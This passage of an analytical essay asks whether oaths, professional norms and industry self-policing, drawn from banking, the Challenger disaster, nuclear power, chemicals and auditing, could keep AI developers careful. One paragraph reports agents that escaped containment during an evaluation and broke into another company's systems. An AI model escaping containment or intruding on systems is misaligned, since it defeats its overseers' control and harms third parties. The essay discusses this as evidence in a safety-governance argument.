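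A more encouraging side finding concerns the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the 44 who did not mention the story would (p = 0.013). The study did not randomly assign students to hear about the scandal, so those who follow the news may simply be more careful people. But the result fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine, which developed its idea of a good doctor partly from its own disasters. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and infamous cases.

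### Reminding bankers that they are bankers

A code describes the values that members of an occupation are meant to hold, but they may have picked up quite different ones from colleagues. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried to measure the effects of those learned values. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. About half answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for, and the rest answered seven on unrelated subjects, such as how much television they watched.

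Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Participants knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win them about $20. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those whose total at least matched that of a randomly drawn pilot-study participant. They could not tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half of its tosses.

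Bankers who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6% of the time, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, a significant difference (p = 0.033). Cohn and colleagues estimate that about 26% of this second group cheated. Thinking about work had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students.

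The researchers also looked for the reason. In a separate experiment with 142 people from the banking industry, the reminder did not change how honest participants expected other bank employees to be. But in the main experiment, the reminder made bankers agree more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success. If that is the right explanation, an occupation can influence its members through the values they associate with it, even when their expectations of colleagues stay the same. People hope a safety ethos would influence AI developers in roughly the same way, although the influence in this study was bad.

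The finding has not held up well. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment elsewhere and found that reminding bankers of their work did not significantly increase dishonesty. However, they approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two, both commercial banks, agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the institutions worried about what the study might find, so Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture took part.

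Both results could be right about the banks they came from. The original effect may also have been a fluke, since it came from one bank and its p-value was not far below the usual threshold for significance. Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the coin-toss data could be explained by something other than dishonesty. One company is not enough to infer the ethics of a whole industry, in banking or in AI, so a careful culture at one AI developer is weak evidence of a careful culture at another.

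Cohn and colleagues recommended an oath for bankers, modelled on doctors' Hippocratic oath and supported by ethics training. They also wanted banks to remove financial rewards for dishonesty and remind employees of their obligations when they make important decisions. Their experiment tested none of these remedies. But the bankers in the control group were honest, which suggests that the purpose of an oath would be to help bankers apply at work the honesty they already have.

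### Two proposed oaths for AI developers

Two recent proposals would give AI developers an oath. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath*, Suskind (2025) drafted nine pledges and named them the Hinton Oath after Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI who has warned that AI systems could escape human control. Suskind, a surgeon, offered the text as a starting point for people who know the field better. The second proposal comes from OCTAI, a group based in theology at Oxford, whose public draft, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, combines an open letter with an oath. Signers swear the oath before witnesses, either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience.

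| Subject | Hinton Oath | Oxford Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Create no tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse | Make one's work governable and an aid to proper human judgement |
| Deception | Build no systems designed to deceive or manipulate, including deepfakes | Embed appropriate truthfulness and describe one's work honestly |
| Training data | Attribute the sources and disclose what data a system uses | No specific pledge |
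| Haste | Prefer the long-term health of people and planet to short-term gain | Build with restraint |
| Conflict with an employer | No specific pledge | Use wisdom in giving voice to conscience (in the letter) |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

The Hinton Oath is stricter than the Oxford Oath. Taken literally, its pledge about control would forbid an engineer to work on any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) her company plans to publish, because nobody can take back the copies. Under the Oxford Oath, she could argue that the model was governable enough. Colleagues could more easily tell when someone had broken the Hinton Oath, but fewer engineers at frontier developers could honestly take it.

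OCTAI is more realistic about employment, acknowledging in its letter "wide variation in individual agency to effect change or speak out". This variation is real, but signers who stay silent can also use it as an excuse.

Neither oath settles the most common kind of case. Suppose a manager shortens safety tests from eight weeks to six. An engineer could object by appealing to restraint or long-term health, but her manager, who swore the same oath, could reply that six weeks is restrained. Neither oath requires anyone to report a colleague.

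An oath has an advantage over the code in McNamara's experiment because people take it in front of each other. If most of a company's researchers swore the same oath together, each would learn that the others thought they ought to be careful. This could matter if many of them had underestimated their colleagues, as the Oregon landlords did. But the oath would have the same weakness as the vote at Asilomar, because people can say the words without giving anything up. And no one could lose the right to practise for breaking it unless AI development became a licensed occupation.

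### The Challenger launch decision

People who sincerely take such an oath could still end up breaking it if their idea of what counts as safe changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a change at NASA in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation repeatedly departs from a standard, sees no harm come of it, and gradually treats the departure as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account and applies it to AI companies.

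In the years before the Challenger disaster, engineers saw that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, were eroding in flight. They documented the erosion and discussed it openly, but each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA took the flight as further evidence that the erosion was an acceptable risk. After enough flights, engineers came to expect the erosion they had once seen as a warning.

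Production pressure made the new interpretation harder to challenge. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and further delay was unwelcome. At first, engineers had to show that a shuttle was safe before it could fly, but by 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe, which is much harder when the evidence is incomplete.

Vaughan's third element is structural secrecy, by which she meant that information may not reach decision-makers because of how an organisation is structured, even if nobody covers it up. In a large organisation people specialise and report upwards through a hierarchy, so a person who understands a danger may be several steps away from the person who decides. NASA's safety engineers also reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

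On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor for the space shuttle's boosters, held an emergency teleconference with NASA administrators and argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the boosters' O-rings would fail. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overrode the engineers and recommended the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

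Vaughan argued that the people who authorised the launch were competent, and that years of accepting anomalies had led them to believe sincerely that it was safe. She rejected the explanation many people would give, that managers were "amoral calculators" who weighed lives against a schedule and chose the schedule.

Their mistake was partly statistical. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the programme would still have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. So no one could tell from those 24 successes whether the shuttle was safe or would probably kill a crew within the next few years. A record of past safety is even weaker evidence for AI models, because each new model is more capable than the last and may fail in ways its predecessors could not.

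This is a serious problem for the idea that an ethos can resist competition. In the worked example, a company incurs the penalty e when it does something its people regard as careless. People at NASA may have been as ashamed of carelessness as ever, and the ethos would have felt just as strong to them, but they regarded fewer things as careless.

### The same pattern in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies already have the conditions for this kind of drift. The companies compete with one another, and so do their governments. The companies treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives. Barkett and colleagues add a fourth condition, the erosion of independent oversight, and illustrate it with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in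 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers. AI companies similarly write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

The evidence for these four claims is uneven. The claim about oversight is the best supported, since anyone can read the frameworks and see who enforces them. The claim that the burden of proof has shifted inside AI companies is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues support it mainly with works about the general pressures of an AI race, including the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neither could show how a company now decides whether to release a model. That would require records of release meetings, or at least testimony from people who attended them.

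Their most dramatic evidence is an incident of July 2026. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped containment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that the containment failed. It would also show normalisation if OpenAI's staff had noticed smaller escapes beforehand, discussed them and come to accept them, as NASA accepted erosion. But a company can have a bad accident the first time something goes wrong.

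Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun", and that the resignations and policy changes they cite could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes it more credible that drift is a general feature of risky industries, but it doesn't establish how often drift leads to disaster either.

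They sensibly propose that researchers collect every revision of every company's safety framework and record whether it loosened or tightened the rules and what had happened just before. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if they are drifting. But new safety findings and rival releases are now so frequent that most revisions will follow some of each, so the direction of the changes is probably more useful evidence than their timing.

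The analogy has two further weaknesses. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas AI developers often can't agree on whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI companies also know much more about this danger than NASA did. They employ safety researchers, and some of their leaders often talk about catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't prevent drift while the structures that cause it remain in place, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The *Challenger* case partly supports their reply, because the engineers knew about the erosion for years.

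### Engineers who see the problem

Vaughan explained how people stop seeing a risk, but many AI engineers seem to see the risks and feel unable to act on them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted to introduce but felt they couldn't, a situation the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

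The interviewees blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said that raising concerns harmed people professionally, and that more training for individual engineers would not help.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that people who raise ethical issues in technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. *Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical paper that draws on existing studies of AI developers, concludes that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions but lack a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the emissions-cheating devices but did not take their concerns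 to the authorities.

Interviews are limited evidence here because people rarely describe themselves as indifferent to ethics, and engineers who agree to a long conversation on the subject may care more than most. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. The interviews also didn't focus on frontier developers, whose staff have scarcer skills and may find it easier to object.

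Vlasceanu's conclusion seems right about engineers who already care, but too strong as a claim about engineers in general. In the experiment on the ACM code, two in five professionals chose to write test-evading software for a fictional company, which is surprising if engineers know what is right and only their employers stop them. Perhaps they imagined the pressures of a real job and answered accordingly. But some of them may not have seen much wrong with it, and more awareness could still help them.

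### Ethics teams without authority

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines how teams given the job of objecting have fared at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe formal ethical oversight that has little effect on a company's decisions. This differs from ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image. A company can suppress ethics without meaning to, for example by letting its ethics team advise on a launch but not delay it, or by shortening the schedule until a review is only a formality. It can also divide responsibility among so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.

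Frimpong compared public documents from the four companies along five dimensions, including whether those in charge of oversight could influence a release and whether staff could escalate a concern. All four had visible principles and review structures, but in his reading those structures had less authority than their prominence suggested, and competition widened the gap. At Google, for example, he found responsibility for ethics spread across engineering, policy, legal, product and research units.

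Frimpong's comparison provides useful vocabulary, but it can't establish that competition caused the weakness. He deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics or governance, and he included none under weak competition to compare them with. He also did all the coding himself from public sources, which he acknowledges reveal little about internal decisions.

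Microsoft is the hardest case for his thesis to explain. He found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI and took this as a sign that even mature governance is exposed to suppression, but it could equally be a sign that mature governance works. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how often Microsoft's reviewers asked for a delay and how often they got one.

### When written values help

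Written values are most likely to help when they are specific enough for a colleague to notice a breach, which "We take safety seriously" is not. If the rule is "We do not release a model until the safety team has signed the test report," an engineer can cite it when a manager wants to launch on Friday without a signature. She can ask the company to do what it said it would, rather than present her objection as a personal scruple. McNamara and colleagues mention this benefit in their review of earlier research, which describes codes as giving employees a reason to decline unethical work. It probably matters more than any effect a code has on people's private convictions.

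When people encounter a rule also affects whether they follow it. A new employee who reads a values statement in her first week will have forgotten most of it by her first launch. A rule that applies in the release meeting, where the burden of proof tends to shift, has a better chance of influencing her decisions. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage of a release and having managers answer safety objections in writing. They also want objections to reach someone outside the chain of command that is trying to ship the product.

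A document with a date on it can also slow the drift that Vaughan described. People who have grown used to a lower standard will find it hard to remember the earlier one, but they can look it up. This works only if the company keeps the old versions public and explains its changes. If it quietly rewrites the document to match its current practice, readers can't use the document to see that the practice has changed.

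A statement of values does harm when leaders treat it as proof that the company already follows it. Suppose a company lists openness to criticism among its values, and an employee complains that her manager punished her for criticising a decision. Leaders who regard openness as a goal can take her complaint as evidence that they are falling short. If they think the company is already open, they will be inclined to conclude that she has misunderstood. The statement then makes the company less open than it would have been without one, because its leaders stop looking for the problem.

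When regulators and customers ask to see policies, companies can respond by hiring people to write them. The Manchester researchers call the result "compliance theatre", and there are signs of it in the job market. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that ethics-focused positions, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of "Responsible Tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance roles grew quickly. If the total number of jobs grew, the fall in share overstates the decline in ethics positions, and some compliance staff surely do careful safety work. But compliance officers usually have to show that the company has met a requirement, while an ethicist's job is at least sometimes to ask whether the company should go ahead with a project.

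People who sincerely hold their stated values can also struggle to act on them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had often seen how difficult it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* Anthropic has written more about its values than most companies, so a lack of written values was presumably not the cause.

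An outsider who wants to know whether a company's stated values affect its conduct can look for decisions in which the company gave something up to follow them, such as postponing a launch because a test was unfinished. If the company can't point to any, its values may have no effect on what it does. Its staff may also have absorbed the values so thoroughly that nobody proposed skipping the test, but outsiders have no reason to assume this without seeing how the company behaves when a competitor is about to overtake it.

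## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and auditing

A company can ignore its own values more easily if nobody else is entitled to check on it. In some industries, companies have agreed to check on one another, usually after a disaster at one of them damaged them all. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Large accounting firms, by contrast, had been reviewing one another's work since the 1970s when Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 with accounts that Arthur Andersen had approved. Congress then replaced the firms' arrangement.

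| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Auditing before 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm | Run plants better than the law requires | Keep reducing pollution and accidents | Judge a client's accounts independently |
| Who watched | INPO's inspectors and a government regulator | At first, each company assessed itself | Another accounting firm, every three years |
| What a breach cost | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, sometimes a shutdown | An offer of help | Little, until a scandal became public |
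| Under commercial pressure | Mostly held, with serious lapses | Failed on pollution, did better on accidents | Gave way to consulting fees |

### Why companies want to police each other

Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so they treat the whole industry alike. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, for example, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares this shared reputation to a fishery, which every fisherman loses if some overfish. After Three Mile Island, INPO's first chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

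Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, affected the share prices of chemical companies. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value over five days. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%. These are small movements in noisy data, but they fit what managers were saying at the time. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

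Being hostages gives companies a reason to want policing, but little reason to be careful themselves. In the earlier worked example, two companies could each finish their safety tests or go fast. Suppose a fast company's accidents also reduce its rival's payoff by 1 on average. A company loses that 1 whenever its rival is fast, whatever it does itself, so its own best choice stays the same. With an ethos of e = 0.5, both still go fast, and each ends up with 0.5 instead of 1.5. But moving to mutual care would now gain each company 2.5, up from 1.5. Both should therefore be willing to give up more for an institution that makes everyone careful, though each will still be tempted to cheat on it.

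### Nuclear power

INPO asks for more than compliance with the law. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, it aims to promote excellence in nuclear safety, and member companies help write its standards but INPO has the final decision. Its inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where problems usually go unnoticed. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

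After inspecting a plant, INPO gives it a numerical grade, which it keeps from the public but shows to the utilities' chief executives. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst. The few dozen people who best understand a low ranking, and whose opinions the executive at the bottom is likely to care about most, are in the same room.

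A bad grade also costs a plant money, because insurers use it to set premiums. The Price-Anderson Act strengthens this link by requiring the operators of all large US reactors to contribute when the cost of an accident at any one of them exceeds that plant's own cover. The blogger Devanney argues that the Act made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board. The CSIS slides list leadership changes and shutdowns among the possible results.

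Members did not accept all this at once. Some challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry asked a group of senior executives to review it. The review increased INPO's authority, though it could easily have been used to weaken INPO.

Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change how it ran the plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then had much more leverage. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter that blamed senior management, and the company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

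INPO could shame Philadelphia Electric, but only the regulator, the NRC, could stop the company from running the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study mainly about chemicals, repeats Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It counts two occasions on which INPO gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, one of which ended in an ordered shutdown. INPO presumably has good reason to share its assessments rarely, since plant staff would be less frank with its inspectors if everything they admitted went to the government.

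It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Rees, who interviewed well over a hundred people, describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards, and sees INPO as a powerful force behind the change. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every US utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. INPO's confidentiality helps its inspectors but prevents outsiders from checking its results. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives some of the credit to anti-nuclear protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants.

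The regulator was not always reliable either. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 plants, and that the NRC had treated some of these problems as resolved since 1978. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold back the pressure. The owner had resisted closing the plant early for an inspection, and the NRC had agreed to let it run some weeks longer. INPO's grades and closed meetings had not prevented these failures.

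Companies that did not experience Three Mile Island are a newer test of the industry's self-policing. Dozens of firms, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, explained that, as businesses, they will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits. Some have a fair excuse, because INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors and many of the newcomers have only designs on paper. Oklo, one of the newcomers, said it hoped to join this year, and INPO was in talks with about a dozen other companies.

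Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed while the NRC was inspecting utilities closely and their executives believed that one accident could ruin them all. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, but new companies stay out of INPO, neither organization will be watching those companies closely.

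### Chemicals

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had much weaker means of enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, when the public had largely lost confidence in chemical companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

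The codes prescribed activities without setting targets. They required continuing reductions in waste, for instance, without saying how large, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Members that seemed slow received offers of help. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox point out that this was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

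King and Lenox used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test whether shame, new values and shared expertise could make companies behave better without formal penalties. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to the programme at any one time, and the rest were the comparison group.

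The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, because simply adding up the pounds released would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

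Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. This makes sense because well-known companies had the most to lose from a bad reputation, and heavy polluters had the most to gain from a respectable label. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the second motive as adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the members its organizers least want.

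Members did not improve faster than other companies. They improved more slowly in one statistical model, and in another, which looks at how companies changed when they joined or left, membership made no significant difference. Members did get cleaner, as the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

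These results have weaknesses. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were. In an early version of a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that the second model depends on the few plants whose status changed, and that the data on changes in production were poor. The effect of joining is also hard to separate from the reasons for joining, because a company that finds pollution hard to reduce may join to get help.

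To deal with this last problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no direct reason to pollute less. If pollution in Louisiana changes when Dow faces such pressure elsewhere, the change is therefore more likely to result from membership. The method fails if Dow copies improvements from one plant to another, and the researchers tried to test for this.

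The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase equals roughly four years of decline. The early version found increases of only 7–9% in pollution relative to a plant's size, and only in some of its calculations. The exact figure therefore deserves little confidence, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

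The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Their 2013 paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimates that membership of the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

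The most likely reason the same programme failed on pollution but succeeded on accidents is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, whereas lawful emissions do none of these things. Companies therefore have good reason to use what they learn from their peers about preventing explosions. If this is right, a weak norm works mainly where companies already have strong reasons of their own to follow it.

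The improvement may also have been temporary. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found no significant reduction in members' accidents relative to other companies between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme worked only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### When outsiders began to check

An obvious remedy was to have someone outside the company check its work. Responsible Care introduced visits by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. In 1992 a consumer group had telephoned 192 plants to ask nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, two years after peer visits began, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to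 give the information.

From 2005, every member of the programme needed a certificate from an independent body, renewed every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect of the requirement on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

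These findings count against the idea that independent auditing would fix a weak safety programme. Part of the reason is probably that the certifiers assessed management practices, and a company can have well-run committees and complete records while its plant pollutes as much as before. An outside check on AI developers could fail in the same way if it confirmed only that a company had followed its own procedures.

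Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, accidents at chemical plants had a negligible effect on other companies' share prices. The improvement came specifically from accidents at member companies, and Barnett and King think better communication explains it. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager said after a tour that he no longer had his earlier fears. Given the figures on accidents, some of that reassurance may have been deserved. But companies that share a reputation, unlike fishermen who share a fishery, can protect it by changing public opinion, which is often cheaper than operating more safely.

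### Auditing

Auditing is the most discouraging case for anyone who hopes to turn AI development into a profession, because accounting already was one. It had examinations, licences, a binding code and the power to expel members. The code's central requirement was independence. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the auditor, so investors depend on the auditor's willingness to tell the company what it doesn't want to hear.

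From the late 1970s, large accounting firms also had another firm review their quality controls every three years. No large firm ever failed a review. By the end of the 1990s there were only five of them, so a firm that was tough on a competitor could expect the same treatment when its own turn came. All five were also tempted to go easy on the companies they audited, because they were earning more and more from selling those companies consulting services.

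In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The other work gave Enron a way to put pressure on the auditors, because it could give a consulting contract to another firm without outsiders noticing, whereas dismissing an auditor makes investors suspicious. Enron also complained about Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, who had objected to several of Enron's transactions. Andersen then took him off the account in 2001.

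Andersen depended entirely on its reputation, and Enron brought in little more than half a percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, so the risk made no sense for the firm as a whole. But much of the Enron audit partner's career depended on that one client. A firm's interest in its reputation will not restrain the people who make its decisions if losing a client would hurt them much sooner than a damaged reputation would.

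Andersen's peers did nothing to stop this. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Andersen released a review in which Deloitte & Touche, one of its main competitors, found Andersen's quality controls adequate. The serious consequences came from outside the profession. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

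Congress concluded that auditors could not police one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, and compulsory fees fund it. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

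The board has found far more problems than the firms used to find when they reviewed one another. Its staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is lower. Public inspection has also created new ways to cheat. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because staff had used leaked information about which of its audits the board was going to inspect. Congress limited auditors' conflict of interest but did not remove it, because companies still pay for their own audits.

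### How far the cases apply to AI companies

AI developers have much more to gain from cutting corners than nuclear utilities had. When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover safety costs from their customers. A utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia everything it knew without losing any customers. An AI company that shares its methods may be helping a competitor take its customers, and if it admits a failure to rival chief executives, some of them will see a chance to win business from it. In this respect AI companies look much more like the auditors, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that they could copy INPO.

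Self-regulation may survive competition, though. Since the 1990s many American reactors have sold their power in competitive wholesale markets, and INPO still operates. But a reactor can normally sell all the power it produces at the market price, so it would not gain customers by finishing its tests early.

The hostage effect depends on whether a failure at one company hurts its rivals or helps them. In nuclear power it clearly hurt them. Almost thirty years after Three Mile Island, Barnett and King noted that US regulators had approved no new plants since the accident. In auditing, Andersen's failure did both, because the four surviving firms faced stricter regulation but took over most of its clients. An AI disaster large enough to frighten governments would probably hurt every developer, while a model that gives dangerous advice or leaks private data is more likely to send customers to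 a competitor. AI companies therefore have a much stronger common interest in preventing catastrophes than in preventing ordinary failures, even though they learn to prevent the worst failures by practicing on ordinary ones.

Timing makes this more worrying. Utilities began to treat one another's safety as their own concern after Three Mile Island showed that one company's accident could hurt them all, and chemical companies did the same after Bhopal. Three Mile Island was a lucky warning because it terrified the country while releasing little radiation. AI companies might also get a warning that does little damage, but the first accident bad enough to unite them could instead do irreparable harm. Their leaders do at least talk about catastrophe already, which few utility executives did before 1979.

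AI has few leading developers, and a small group is easier to watch. INPO had several times as many members, 27, when NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it. However, DeepSeek and OpenAI answer to different governments, whereas every American nuclear plant answers to the same regulator. The nuclear industry partly overcame this difficulty after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when operators on both sides of the Cold War set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators. INPO now shares data with the association.

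A reactor's safety is also much easier to grade than an AI system's. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' radiation exposure, and plants of similar design run for decades. AI developers keep replacing their product and disagree about how to measure its safety, so a low grade would be easier to dispute. Nuclear plants also have an unusually strong financial incentive to be safe. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so the maintenance that prevents accidents often pays for itself. Some AI safety work also makes products more reliable, but testing for a rare and catastrophic capability may bring in no revenue.

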